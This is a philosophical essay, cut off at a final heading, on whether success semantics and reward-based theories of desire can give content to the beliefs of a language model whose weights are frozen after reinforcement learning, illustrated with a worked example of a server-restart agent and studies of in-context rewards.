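# Whether a reward present only during training can fix what a deployed model's beliefs mean

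## Background: training reward, frozen weights and beliefs defined by successful action

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what determines a belief's content, or what the belief is about. It holds that a belief is true in just those circumstances in which actions based on it would satisfy the agent's desires. Philosophers developed the theory for people and other animals, whose desires continue to operate while they act. It is harder to apply to a computer model trained by reinforcement learning. During training, a number called the reward makes the model more or less likely to repeat what it has just done, so reward might be the source of any desires the model has. But developers commonly stop this process before they deploy the model. If a belief's content depends on desires, and only reward could have given the model desires, then it is unclear what the deployed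 model's internal states are about, or whether they are about anything.

### How a reward changes a model

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The weights and the wiring determine the network's output for a given input, and training gradually adjusts the weights. A language model first learns to predict text. Post-training then adapts this fluent but unhelpful text predictor for practical use (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

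Much post-training now relies on reward. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a positive, negative or zero reward after it acts, and this number does not indicate what the right action would have been.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic rule for turning that number into a change of weights:

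change in θ = α(r − b)∇log π(action)

Here θ is a weight (or the whole list of them) and π(action) is the probability the model gave to the action it took. The term ∇log π(action) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. The reward r is compared with a baseline b, often an average of rewards, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The update makes the action more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Williams proved that these steps on average lead toward higher expected reward, provided that b does not depend on the action chosen. The rule requires no model of where the rewards come from and does not store them, so a reward's only lasting effect is a slight change in the weights.

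*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Williams's rule, known as REINFORCE, as the basis for PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms for post-training language models. It also notes that when rewards are only 0 or 1, the estimated update is zero unless the model has produced at least one correct response in the batch. Such rewards strengthen what a model already sometimes does, but they cannot reinforce a good action that the model never tries.

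Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that subtracting the baseline b from the reward r makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. A popular choice for b is the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same prompt. If every attempt in the group succeeds and earns 1, the mean is also 1, so r − b is zero for each attempt and the rule doesn't change the weights. So even during training, a success doesn't always make the model more likely to repeat what it did.

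How a reward changes a network is a separate question from what the network ends up aiming at. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that the resulting agent need not value reward. It also argues that reward is not best understood as a measure of how good outcomes are. The update rule does not settle whether these grooves amount to desires.

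### The restart agent, before and after freezing

The problem arises even for a simple agent whose only job is to restart a server that has gone down. The agent cannot inspect the server, so it reads a status page. When the page is red, an internal state, S, becomes active and can cause a restart. Otherwise, S stays inactive and the agent does nothing.

The training process bases the reward on a test of the server, not on the status page. It assigns +1 if a restart ended an outage, −1 if a restart interrupted a working server, and 0 if the agent left things alone. We assume that during training a restart always revives a server that is down. In 1,000 training episodes the page is red 400 times, and the server is down in 392 of those. In the other eight, the page is wrong and the server is working.

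Let a single weight θ connect S to the restart. When S is active, the probability of a restart is σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at θ = 0 and rises with θ. Williams worked out this two-option case, in which ∇log π(action) is y − p when S is active, where p is the probability of a restart and y is 1 if the agent restarted and 0 if it did not. When S is inactive, the gradient is zero, so the 600 episodes without a red page leave θ unchanged.

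For example, training begins with the weight θ = 0, so the probability of a restart is p = 0.5, with α = 0.5 and b = 0. The page goes red, the agent happens to restart the server, the server was down, and the reward is 1. This changes θ by 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which raises the probability of a restart from 0.50 to about 0.56. A second success adds about 0.22 to θ and raises the probability to about 0.62. The steps shrink as the restart becomes near certain, and at p = 0.98 a success adds only 0.01 to θ.

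If the page had been wrong in that first episode, the same restart would have earned −1, and the probability would have dropped to about 0.44. But wrong pages are rare. An agent that restarted at every red page would earn 392 − 8 = 384, or an average of 0.96 per red page, so training raises θ on average at every stage. With enough training, the agent almost always restarts when the page is red.

Now suppose the developers freeze the weights right after the first update, which is unrealistically early but keeps the arithmetic simple. The page goes red, S becomes active, the agent restarts the server, and the outage ends, as before. The probability of a restart at the next red page stays at 0.56, and it would stay there after a thousand successes or a thousand pointless interruptions. Freezing the weights has the same effect as setting α to zero. The operators could keep testing the server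 and logging a +1 or a −1 each time, but those numbers would not change θ.

Freezing preserves everything that training had built up to that point. S still follows the status page and still causes restarts, at whatever rate training gave it. A frozen language model is more flexible because, as Millière and Buckner describe, it generates text by feeding the growing sequence back into itself. A line reporting that a restart failed can therefore change what the model does next. But the line is only a new input to the same weights, and a fresh session without it would begin where the old one began. The restart agent has no such memory, so it is an example without this complication.

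### Beliefs defined by successful action

A belief has a truth condition, the state of affairs that must hold for it to be true. For example, the belief that the server is down is true if the server is down. A desire has a satisfaction condition, the outcome that would fulfil it, so the desire that the outage end is satisfied if the outage ends. These definitions don't explain how a physical state in a brain or a neural network comes to have one condition rather than another.

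Frank Ramsey gave one answer in his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore on the analysis of judgment. He imagined a chicken that refuses to eat a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. One might say that the chicken believes the caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean only that its behaviour is "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". On this view, the content of the belief is the condition under which the action is useful. Ramsey offered this account only for this simple kind of belief, and treated beliefs expressed in words differently.

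J. T. Whyte turned the remark into a general theory in the 1990s, and replaced Ramsey's "useful" with the fulfilment of desires. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, sets out the resulting principles, two of which matter at this point. In plain words they are these:

- The belief rule: a belief's truth condition is the state of affairs in which the actions it causes, in combination with desires, would satisfy those desires.
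- The desire rule: a desire's satisfaction condition is the outcome that the actions it causes would bring about, if the beliefs combining with it were true.

To apply the belief rule to S, we assume for now that the agent wants outages to end. S causes a restart, which satisfies that desire if the server is down but not if the server is working. So S is the belief that the server is down.

Under the belief rule, S is about the server rather than the page, even though S follows the page without exception. This is much of the theory's appeal. If a state's content were whatever it correlated with most closely, S would be about the page, since S is active in all 400 red-page episodes and the server is down in only 392 of them. S would then never be in error, and the eight bad restarts could not count as mistakes about the server, whereas the belief rule treats them as cases of false belief.

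"Belief" and "desire" here mean states with the roles just described, whatever the states are made of, so calling S a belief implies nothing about consciousness or feeling. Philosophers have used "belief" in a similarly thin sense before. Ramsey applied the word to a chicken's avoidance of caterpillars, and Fred Dretske, as Butlin reports, was willing to say that a bird "believes" red pellets are in front of it once learning has connected the right visual state to pecking. This report defines the words at the start because, as Millière and Buckner warn, researchers use them in different senses and so talk past one another.

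One well-known difficulty for the belief rule is that most actions depend on several beliefs at once, so a true belief may lead to failure because another is false. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, replies that the rule should apply to all of an agent's beliefs together, like a set of simultaneous equations, so that each belief's truth condition is whatever it contributes across the many actions it helps to cause. The restart agent avoids this complication because S causes its actions without other beliefs.

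A theory that defines beliefs by successful action faces the problem of obstacles, which is that an action can fail even when all the agent's beliefs are true. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of someone who correctly believes that they poured water into a flask but goes thirsty because the flask has a hole they don't know about. Similarly, restarting a server won't revive it if its disk has failed. Whyte's answer was that agents also believe that nothing stands in their way, so one of their beliefs is false after all. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, argues that this answer fails. If the extra belief is just what an agent needs in order to be moved to act, its truth doesn't guarantee success, because people often act on a mere chance of success. If it is defined as whatever else must be true to guarantee success, the theory is true by definition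 and explains nothing.

Nanay's remedy is to return to something closer to Ramsey's view and apply the idea only to the simple states that directly guide action. S seems to be such a state. González de Prado Salas thinks that obstacles cause trouble even for this reduced version, and the example supports at least part of that worry. Strictly applied, the belief rule makes S the belief that the server is down *and that a restart would revive it*. Training never separated the two, because by assumption every restart of a dead server worked. The truth condition of S seems to include everything that success depends on, which is a real problem because nobody would naturally put that much into the belief. But "the server is down" is close enough for examining what desire contributes, because both versions of the content rest on the same assumption about what the agent wants.

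### Why the two rules are not enough

Without that assumption, the rules no longer give S any particular content. The belief rule uses the satisfaction condition of the desire to determine the truth condition of S, but the desire rule uses the truth condition of S to determine that satisfaction condition. Papineau compares this to "trying to solve a single equation with two unknowns".

The two rules allow more than one interpretation of the restart agent's belief and desire. In the pair already given, S is the belief that the server is down and the agent wants outages ended. But both rules also hold if S is the belief that the server is *working* and the agent wants working servers interrupted. A restart then satisfies the desire exactly when S is true, and if S is true, the restart brings about exactly the outcome the agent wants. The rules hold again if the agent wants only for a restart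 command to go out, in which case every restart succeeds, whatever the state of the server, and S is true no matter what. Papineau argues more abstractly that if one assignment of contents fits the rules, shuffling what the names and predicates refer to, in the same way for beliefs and desires, yields another that fits equally well.

The saboteur reading is perverse, and it makes S false in 392 of the 400 red-page episodes. Excluding it on that ground would require a principle that does not follow from the two rules, namely that we should prefer the reading on which most beliefs are true. That principle is also a poor one for this purpose, because it would favour the reading on which the agent only wants to issue restart commands, where S is never false.

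Each rule can mention what the other defines without circularity, because several terms can be defined together by their places in a pattern. For example, we can define two kinds of state as those that together cause behaviour, where the behaviour brings about the condition belonging to one whenever the condition belonging to the other holds. But all three readings of the restart agent fit this definition, so it does not determine the content of either state.

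At least some desires must get their satisfaction conditions from something other than the content of beliefs. Papineau derives these conditions from the results that desires are biologically supposed to produce. Whyte derives them, for a class of "basic" desires, from reinforcement, in which getting what one wants makes one more likely to repeat what led to it. He hoped that the basic desires would then give content to the beliefs that combine with them to produce action, that those beliefs would give content to further desires, and so on.

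Chandler objects that this outward progress cannot get started. Suppose S also combined with a second desire, to keep the operators informed, and so caused the agent to send an email. The belief rule covers *any* desire with which a belief combines, so we would need to know the second desire's satisfaction condition before applying the rule to S. But S was supposed to help supply that condition. If S combines with no second desire, it has no further desire to give content to. The objection seems right about a procedure that goes one step at a time. It is less clear that the objection defeats a joint solution, of the kind Papineau proposes for beliefs, that takes the satisfaction conditions of the basic desires as known and works out everything else together, though this might leave some contents undetermined. The restart agent has one belief and at most one desire, so it needs only one satisfaction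 condition from outside the two rules.

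## Desire defined by reinforcement, and why a frozen model fails the definition

Whyte proposed a source for that satisfaction condition in *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991). He started from two things that commonly happen when people get what they want: the desire goes away, and they become more likely to act in the same way when the desire returns. Someone who craves chocolate goes to the fridge and eats some. The craving stops, and the next craving is likelier to lead to the fridge. Chandler, who uses this example, turns the idea into a definition. An outcome O is the satisfaction condition of a basic desire D if and only if:

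- D causes some action, the action causes O, and O makes D go away; and
- D's going away in this manner raises the probability that D will cause the same action in future.

The last clause is the reinforcement condition. Bertrand Russell's 1921 account relied only on desires going away, and Chandler points out that a glass of sour milk can end a person's hunger even though it isn't what a hungry person wants. The reinforcement condition excludes sour milk because drinking it doesn't encourage anyone to drink it the next time they are hungry.

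The definition doesn't refer to what a belief is about, so it can fix a desire's satisfaction condition without relying on the belief rule or the desire rule. Whyte never meant it to cover every desire. For example, fulfilling a wish to be cremated cannot reinforce anything in the person who had it, because that person is already dead. Whyte left such desires to the desire rule, which could apply once some beliefs had content.

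### Unnoticed cherries and imitation cherries

Whyte saw that this simple version gives wrong answers. Suppose a woman wants to have some cherries, and a friend secretly slips a bag of them into her handbag. She now has what she wanted, but because she doesn't know it, she goes on wanting cherries and doesn't become more likely to repeat anything she did. The definition therefore implies that having cherries was not what she wanted.

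The definition can also count something as satisfying a desire when it doesn't. Suppose a woman wants to eat only genuine cherries, because she thinks they are healthier, but she cannot taste the difference between them and good imitations. A dishonest seller gives her imitations. Her desire goes away, and she becomes more likely to buy from the same seller. The imitations meet both clauses of the definition, though they are what she wanted to avoid.

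Whyte's repair was to ask what would happen under "normal conditions". His test was that O must go on ending the desire and reinforcing the behaviour however much the agent's perception improved. With better perception, the woman would notice the cherries in her handbag and reject the imitations. He could not define normal conditions as those in which desires go away and reinforce behaviour just when the agent gets what she wants, since that would assume what he set out to explain. He also could not define them as the usual conditions, because a mistake can be usual.

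Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular, because we cannot decide which changes to someone's perception are improvements without assuming something about what that person wants. Whyte could reply that an improvement is any gain in the ability to tell things apart, which doesn't mention desires. But this definition is too broad. An ability to tell subatomic particles apart would be a gain, yet how the woman would then react to a cherry seems irrelevant to what she wants now. A finer palate might even change her desire, so that she would accept only cherries of a particular sourness. To exclude these cases, we have to know which distinctions matter to her present desire. So the charge of circularity seems right, although it takes a longer argument than Hattiangadi's to show it.

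A different repair keeps the simple definition but changes the desires it applies to. Shojaeenejad's thesis *Success Semantics* (2017) starts from "immediate desires" for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste, rather than Whyte's desires for things like chocolate. Later work on the proposal calls these states sensory inclinations and includes hunger, thirst and the urge to scratch an itch. Whyte's examples caused trouble because a desire for cherries goes away when the agent *believes* she has cherries, whereas a craving for a cherry-like taste goes away when she has the taste, whatever she believes. The imitation cherries are then no counterexample, because they provide the taste she craved.

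Shojaeenejad builds the rest in levels. Immediate desires give content to the simplest beliefs, those beliefs give content to a further level of desires, and so on. This avoids Chandler's objection to Whyte's outward progress by restricting the belief rule, so that only desires of the same level as a belief help to fix its content, not *all* the desires it combines with. The drawback is that if those desires leave the content vague, desires from higher levels cannot make it more precise. For example, a belief that food is in the cupboard may guide both a hungry person's search and their plans for a dinner party, but only the hunger would help to fix what the belief is about.

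It's unclear how this repair applies to the restart agent, even setting freezing aside, because we have no reason to think that the agent has tastes or itches. We could replace the experience with an internal state, such as the one the agent is in when the status page isn't red. But Shojaeenejad's immediate desires, like Whyte's basic desires, must still meet the reinforcement condition.

### The reinforcement condition before and after freezing

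The restart agent has no separate part we would call a desire, so D can stand for whatever makes the active state S lead to a restart. When an outage ends, the page stops being red, S becomes inactive, and D no longer affects what the agent does. This is a generous reading of the clause about desires going away, but that clause is not the agent's main difficulty.

During training, the reinforcement condition gives a sensible result, because ending an outage makes the next restart more likely and interrupting a working server makes it less likely. This excludes the saboteur reading. It also excludes the reading on which the agent wants only to send restart commands, since a command sent to a working server would then also have to make the next restart more likely. The belief rule and the desire rule had excluded neither reading.

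After the model is frozen, no outcome makes the next restart more likely, so D has no satisfaction condition. The belief rule requires a desire with a satisfaction condition, so S has no truth condition.

This argument might seem to also deny desires to a person or animal that has fully mastered a task, since they too stop learning from success. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes an experiment in which Schultz and colleagues (1992) gave monkeys apple juice for pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, the activity of the monkeys' dopamine neurons, which Pober treats as a learning signal, jumped when the juice arrived. Later, when the monkeys pressed only the left lever, it jumped at the light and no longer at the juice, because the juice was exactly what they expected. Taken literally, the reinforcement condition implies that the monkeys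 stopped wanting juice once they became good at getting it.

A more charitable version of the condition covers the monkeys by counting an outcome as reinforcing if the behaviour ends up stronger than it would have been without it. On Pober's description, the learning signal depends on the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The juice was therefore still maintaining the habit, since a missing cup would have produced a negative signal and weakened it.

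A restart agent that has learned well but is still in training passes this test too. Suppose the probability of a restart is 0.98 and the baseline b, the average reward per restart at a red page, is 0.96. With α = 0.5, a success changes θ by 0.5 × (1 − 0.96) × 0.02 = 0.0004, and a pointless interruption changes it by 0.5 × (−1 − 0.96) × 0.02 = −0.0196. Success hardly strengthens the behaviour, but failure would have weakened it. In the frozen agent both changes are zero, so it fails even the charitable version. Having little left to learn doesn't explain this failure, because the agent still in training also has little left to learn and passes.

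Under Whyte's normal conditions, we already imagine the agent with better perception. We could also imagine it with its weights unfrozen, but then we would have to choose a reward. If the developers resumed training with +1 for every interruption of a working server, interruptions would be what reinforced the agent's behaviour. If we insist on the original reward, we are appealing to the agent's history, which Whyte's definition doesn't mention.

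The problem for frozen models can now be set out as an argument:

1. A belief's truth condition depends on the satisfaction conditions of the desires it serves.
2. Only the training reward could give this model's basic desires their satisfaction conditions.
3. A reward can do this only if it can reinforce the model's behaviour at the time when the belief causes action.
4. Nothing reinforces the behaviour of a frozen model.
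5. Therefore, the training reward does not fix the truth condition of any of the frozen model's beliefs.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are enough for this conclusion if a reward can affect truth conditions only through desires, as success semantics holds. Adding premise 2 rules out any other source of truth conditions, so the beliefs have none. Premise 2 is true of the restart agent by stipulation, because only the reward shaped its single weight. It is less certain for a language model, which learned to predict text before anyone rewarded it. Premise 3 applies the reinforcement condition to the present, so reinforcement must be possible now and past reinforcement is not enough.

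### Theories that define desire by reward learning

Dretske also tied desire to learning, in a 1988 account that Chandler notes is similar to Whyte's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Dretske held that an agent's desires determine which states of affairs will drive its reward-based learning, but he did not offer this as a complete theory of desire. If an agent's reward learning is switched off, no state of affairs drives it, so the agent's desires have nothing to determine. Dretske's claim leaves open whether such an agent has no desires or merely idle ones. His account of belief appeals to past learning, so he might well have preferred to call them idle.

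Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder define desire in terms of reward in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their theory, to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. They explain, in a passage quoted by the blog post *The Reward System Theory of Desire* (2018), that an agent does this if its reward system responds to representations of the thing in a way that directly raises the chance of a positive learning signal. A positive signal strengthens the tendency of one mental state to cause another, a negative signal weakens it, and a neutral signal leaves it unchanged.

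Because the theory concerns the response to a *representation* of the outcome, it easily handles the case of the unnoticed cherries. The woman has no representation of cherries in her handbag, so the absence of a learning signal is no evidence that she didn't want them. But success semantics can't simply use this answer, because it needs basic desires whose satisfaction conditions don't depend on what any belief is about, and Arpaly and Schroeder's definition uses the content of representations from the start. That would be harmless only if some other theory supplied the content. Schroeder may have had one in mind, since Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of his 2004 book, places him in a representationalist tradition he took over from Dretske.

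The theory's implications for a frozen agent depend on what freezing removes. Arpaly and Schroeder want to explain standing desires, which people keep while asleep or under anaesthetic. As Pober reports, Schroeder identifies such a desire with a lasting organisation of the reward system, which would help to produce a learning signal if the right representation occurred. Pober compares it to a light bulb that stays in place while the switch is off. So a pause in learning need not remove a desire. But the restart agent differs from a sleeper because, during training, the developers' test produced the reward and their program changed the weight, and neither was part of the agent. On this theory, it is doubtful that the restart agent had a desire even before freezing, unless we count the training equipment as part of it.

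Other designs come closer. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, applies the reward theory to actor-critic programs, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect. If developers deployed such a program with its critic running but all its weights frozen, the critic would keep producing signals that changed nothing. Tan's definition might still allow this program to have desires, because it requires only that reward produce a learning signal, not that it strengthen behaviour. Tan defines reward this way partly because of Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, who cannot move but delight in sunshine and dread storms. Sunshine seems to reward them although they have no behaviour for it to strengthen. Arpaly and Schroeder's division of signals into three kinds suggests that the frozen program would not have desires, since a signal that changes no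 tendency is neutral, however large its value. But they add "all else being equal" to their definitions, and one could argue that all else is not equal when the weights are frozen. Their theory does not seem to settle this, because it was written about brains, in which producing the signal and learning from it normally go together.

Pober's revision places desire earlier in the process. On the original theory, a diner who expects to hate frog legs and then loves them must have desired something of the kind all along, perhaps food that tastes like chicken. Pober finds it more natural to say that the diner formed the desire on tasting them. On the revised theory, to desire something is for one's reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding. A frozen critic can still carry expectations, so frozen programs can more easily meet this definition. But Pober identifies desire with a standing tendency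 to base a learning signal on predictive cues, such as the monkeys' light. If nothing in the program can learn, it is again unclear whether any signal counts as a learning signal. The restart agent has no critic and no expectations of reward, so it doesn't meet the revised definition either.

A study by Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001), which Tan describes, shows how reward learning can fail in a living animal. The experimenters played a tone to rats and then stimulated the brain areas that release dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised itself to process that tone better, but not when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there. The blocked cortex is close to a frozen network, since the cause of learning was present but the tissue could not respond to it. However, the experimenters measured how the cortex responded to sound, so their results do not show whether the rats'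 desires changed.

The human case is the most severe form of Parkinson disease, which badly damages the reward system but leaves much else intact. *The Reward System Theory of Desire* quotes Arpaly and Schroeder, who argue that if any other system could drive action or produce joy in place of the reward system, it would show up in these patients, and that no such system has been found. They take this as evidence that desires are states of the reward system.

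For a frozen model, the evidence counts against defining desire by reinforcement. In people, one system seems to drive both learning and action, so severe damage to it impairs both. Freezing the restart agent's weights ends its learning but does not change how it acts. As Pober explains it, Arpaly and Schroeder's method is to find whatever plays the causal role we associate with desire, above all motivating action, and to identify desire with that. In a frozen model, the weights play this role, not the training reward. So someone who applied their method, and not just their conclusion about brains, would have some reason to look for the model's desires in what the weights now do.

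That result would also answer a complaint about reward theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they have little initial plausibility, because they allow a creature to desire sunny days without being moved to act or feeling anything when the sun comes out. A frozen model presents the opposite difficulty. It acts as reliably as ever, but the theory denies that it has desires because it cannot learn. The blog post *The Reward System Theory of Desire* avoids this by identifying a desire with the state that reward *changes*, and by allowing for "fixed" desires, such as an aversion to pain, that no reward can alter. On that view, a frozen model's desires could all be fixed. The proposal rejects premise 3, but it doesn't explain what makes a fixed desire a desire for one thing and not another, which reinforcement was supposed to explain.

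### Scores in the context window

Premise 4 holds for the restart agent, which has no memory. It is less obviously true of networks whose input includes a record of their recent actions. The essay *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a network that learns to choose between two levers. Only one lever gives a reward, and the experimenter occasionally swaps which one. If the network receives its past rewards as input, it can keep adapting after its weights are frozen. After a swap, it picks the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and abruptly switches to the other.

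Something similar happens with language models, whose context window holds all the text they can use at one time. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same task repeatedly, and each new prompt included all its earlier attempts and their numerical rewards. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced the solutions, and another copy with a different prompt scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The instructions alternated between trying something new and building on the highest-scoring attempts.

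After 50 attempts, the model had found a correct solution to 90 of the 100 problems. Sampling answers independently and keeping the best solved 49, even though Song and colleagues used the true answers to choose the best. Performance fell when they removed the rewards. They conclude that language models carry out reinforcement learning while in use, without any change to their weights.

A later experiment casts doubt on how much of this improvement comes from the rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the earlier attempts in the prompt but altered the scores beside them. They used two sets of short programming problems, scored by the share of tests a program passed, and a text-based simulation of science experiments. The open-weight model Qwen-3.5-9B did better with the true scores than with no record of earlier attempts. It did nearly as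 well when the scores were random or missing, and only slightly worse on the programming problems when they were reversed, so that the best attempts had the lowest scores.

Kwon and colleagues then gave six models identical sets of earlier attempts and varied only the scores. In 213 of 360 combinations of a model and a problem, the model did no better than it did without a record of earlier attempts. In another 133, the model improved, but wrong scores helped at least as much as true ones. The improvement depended on true scores in only 14 combinations.

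They also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced a particular earlier program. The table gives the percentage of the model's new answers that matched that program, with and without the record of attempts in the prompt.

| Earlier program | No record | Record without scores | Record with true scores | This program's score reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
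| Highest-scoring | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The scores shift the output in the direction expected from reinforcement. Compared with no score, a true low score makes the worst program a little less likely, and a true high score makes the best one more likely. But just showing the model a program also affects how likely that program is, as does its place in the prompt. Moving the best program to the end raised its rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

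These results don't flatly contradict those of Song and colleagues, who also found that rewards made a difference. The tasks differed, and a score for each step in the Game of 24 gives more information than a single score for a whole program, since it can show which step put 24 out of reach. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models, none of which they knew to have more than 100 billion parameters, so larger models may make more use of the scores.

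The effect disappears when the text leaves the context window, but that doesn't disqualify it as reinforcement in Whyte's sense. Whyte required only that the agent be more likely to repeat the behaviour the next time the desire is active, which can happen several times in one session. The network with the two levers seems to meet this requirement, since a payment makes it more likely to choose the same lever again and repeated failure makes it switch. Premise 4 is therefore false as a claim about all frozen models.

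Language models are a harder case, because a score in the prompt may change what the model *believes* without changing what it desires. *When is reward ever the optimization target* compares this to being told that someone has moved your cheese. You go straight to the new place, before you have found any cheese there, because you already wanted it and now know where it is. Similarly, a model that reads in its prompt that a restart failed could infer that restarts don't work on this server. If scores affect behaviour this way, the effect depends on a desire the model already has and on the content of a belief, and Whyte's basic desires were supposed to explain both.

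When the model could see the true scores, the worst program became 1.8 percentage points more common than it was without a record, and the best program became 1.9 points more common. If making a repeat more likely were enough to satisfy a desire, failure would satisfy the model's desire almost as well as success. The charitable version of the reinforcement condition does better because it compares each program with what would have happened under a different score. But that comparison leaves an effect of at most 1.4 points, which is weak support for a theory of what the model wants.

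Even a strong effect would not make the training reward fix what the deployed model's beliefs are about. The score in the context window is separate from that reward, and whoever writes the prompt chooses it. Suppose a language model trained with the original reward takes over the restart agent's job, and an operator types +1 whenever the model interrupts a working server. If the model responded to those scores as the network responds to its levers, interruptions would reinforce its behaviour for the rest of the session. By Whyte's definition, the model would then have a basic desire for interruptions, although its training had punished them. Premise 2 would be false as well as premise 4, because the model would have a source of desire other than its training reward.

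## Desire as a present disposition of the frozen model

An operator who types scores into the prompt gives the model a source of desire from outside. A more general objection to premise 2 is that the frozen model already has desires because of what it tends to do now, or would do under other conditions. On one version of this dispositional reading, the model desires whatever would reinforce its behaviour if training resumed. On another, it desires whatever it reliably brings about across varied circumstances.

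### What would reinforce the model if training resumed

The counterfactual version changes Whyte's definition very little. A monkey under anaesthetic isn't learning anything, but juice would reinforce its lever-pressing if it woke up, so it seems fair to say it still wants juice. Perhaps the frozen restart agent likewise still wants outages to end, because the end of an outage would reinforce its restarts if the developers unfroze it.

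But the monkey's own brain turns juice into a learning signal, whereas a separate training program did this for the restart agent. Which outcomes would reinforce the agent therefore depends on who resumes the training. Suppose Ada would resume it with the original reward, while Bruno would swap the reward's +1 and −1. If the agent restarts at 98% of red pages, with α = 0.5 and b = 0, restarting a dead server would change θ by +0.01 under Ada and by −0.01 under Bruno. Restarting a working server would have the opposite effects. So by the belief rule, S means that the server is down if Ada would be the next trainer and that it is working if Bruno would be. If nobody is going to resume training, there is no reason to prefer either meaning.

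One could reply that Bruno would be giving the agent a new desire rather than revealing an existing one. After about 120 red pages, his rewards would on average reduce the probability of a restart to a half, while Ada's would leave the agent much as it is. So perhaps only rewards that preserve the present behaviour should count. This restriction excludes Bruno's rewards but allows many others. A trainer who gave a reward of +1 for every restart command would also preserve the behaviour, since the probability of a restart at red pages would move closer to 1 and nothing would change at other times. The restriction also makes the agent's behaviour, rather than any reward, determine what it desires, which is already the other version of the dispositional reading.

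It is also doubtful that the disposition belongs to the model. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, discusses two cases. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because the film only prevents it from dissolving when it is put in water. But a knight in armour is less vulnerable, even though the armour doesn't change the body inside, because vulnerability depends partly on a person's surroundings.

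If freezing is like cling film, then the model itself has the relevant disposition. But the weights alone determine only ∇log π(action), the direction in which θ would move if this gradient were multiplied by a positive number. That amounts to a disposition to repeat whatever earns a positive number, and it is the same for Ada and Bruno. A disposition to be reinforced by *ended outages* also requires equipment that tests servers and turns the results into numbers. It therefore belongs to the model and the equipment together, much as the knight's safety belongs to the knight and the armour together. The desire would then disappear when the developers dismantled the equipment, and change when they replaced it. We could insist that only the original equipment counts, but that again appeals to history.

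A program that contained its own evaluator would be a better candidate for having desires. The critic in an actor-critic program is a partial example of such an evaluator, but the reward still comes from outside the program.

### What the model reliably brings about

The behavioural account of desire does not require a trainer. In its functionalist form, a state counts as a desire because of its role in producing action, whatever the state is made of. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes a well-known statement of this kind of view from Robert Stalnaker (1984). For Stalnaker, people who desire an outcome tend to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true, and people who believe something tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if that belief and their others were true.

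Interpretivism, developed by Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, puts less weight on particular internal states. As *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) puts it, a system has beliefs and desires roughly if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. People meet this condition, unlike apples. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that the dispositional and interpretivist accounts both depend on how an agent is disposed to act.

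Under either form, the training reward causes the desire but does not help determine what the desire is for. Training raised θ until the agent almost always restarted at a red page, and a developer who set the same weight by hand would have given it the same desire. This fits the suggestion in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that an AI system's beliefs and desires may depend on its algorithmic state and relevant conditions in its environment. These factors need not include the system's past.

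Some apparent desires don't come from any particular training reward. *AI Wellbeing* describes simulated characters, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, that combine a language model with a written memory. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. An interpretivist can attribute that desire to the character if it later acts accordingly, even though the desire came from a sentence in the description.

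Many philosophers doubt that being interpretable in this way is enough for real belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by using the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-desires something if its behaviour is interpretable as desiring it. Interpretivists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers is only stipulating what the new word means. In passages quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025), Chalmers calls such states "cheap" and attributes them to a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map, which we can interpret as wanting to traverse the apartment.

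By this standard the restart agent surely has quasi-desires. The prefix "quasi-" usefully lets us set aside whether they are real desires, but it doesn't determine what the agent quasi-desires. We still have to ask whether it quasi-desires an end to outages and, if so, what makes that the object of its quasi-desire rather than something else.

Congdon raises a different objection, that a single prompt can invert a language model's quasi-beliefs. If a user tells the model to play a villain, its apparent values reverse at once, and Congdon thinks this looks more like a context-dependent prediction than a psychological state. The objection has some force against the claim that a model has desires that persist across all conversations, but less against the claim that it has desires that last for one conversation. Whether language models have stable aims of either kind is partly an empirical question.

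### Evidence of stable aims in language models

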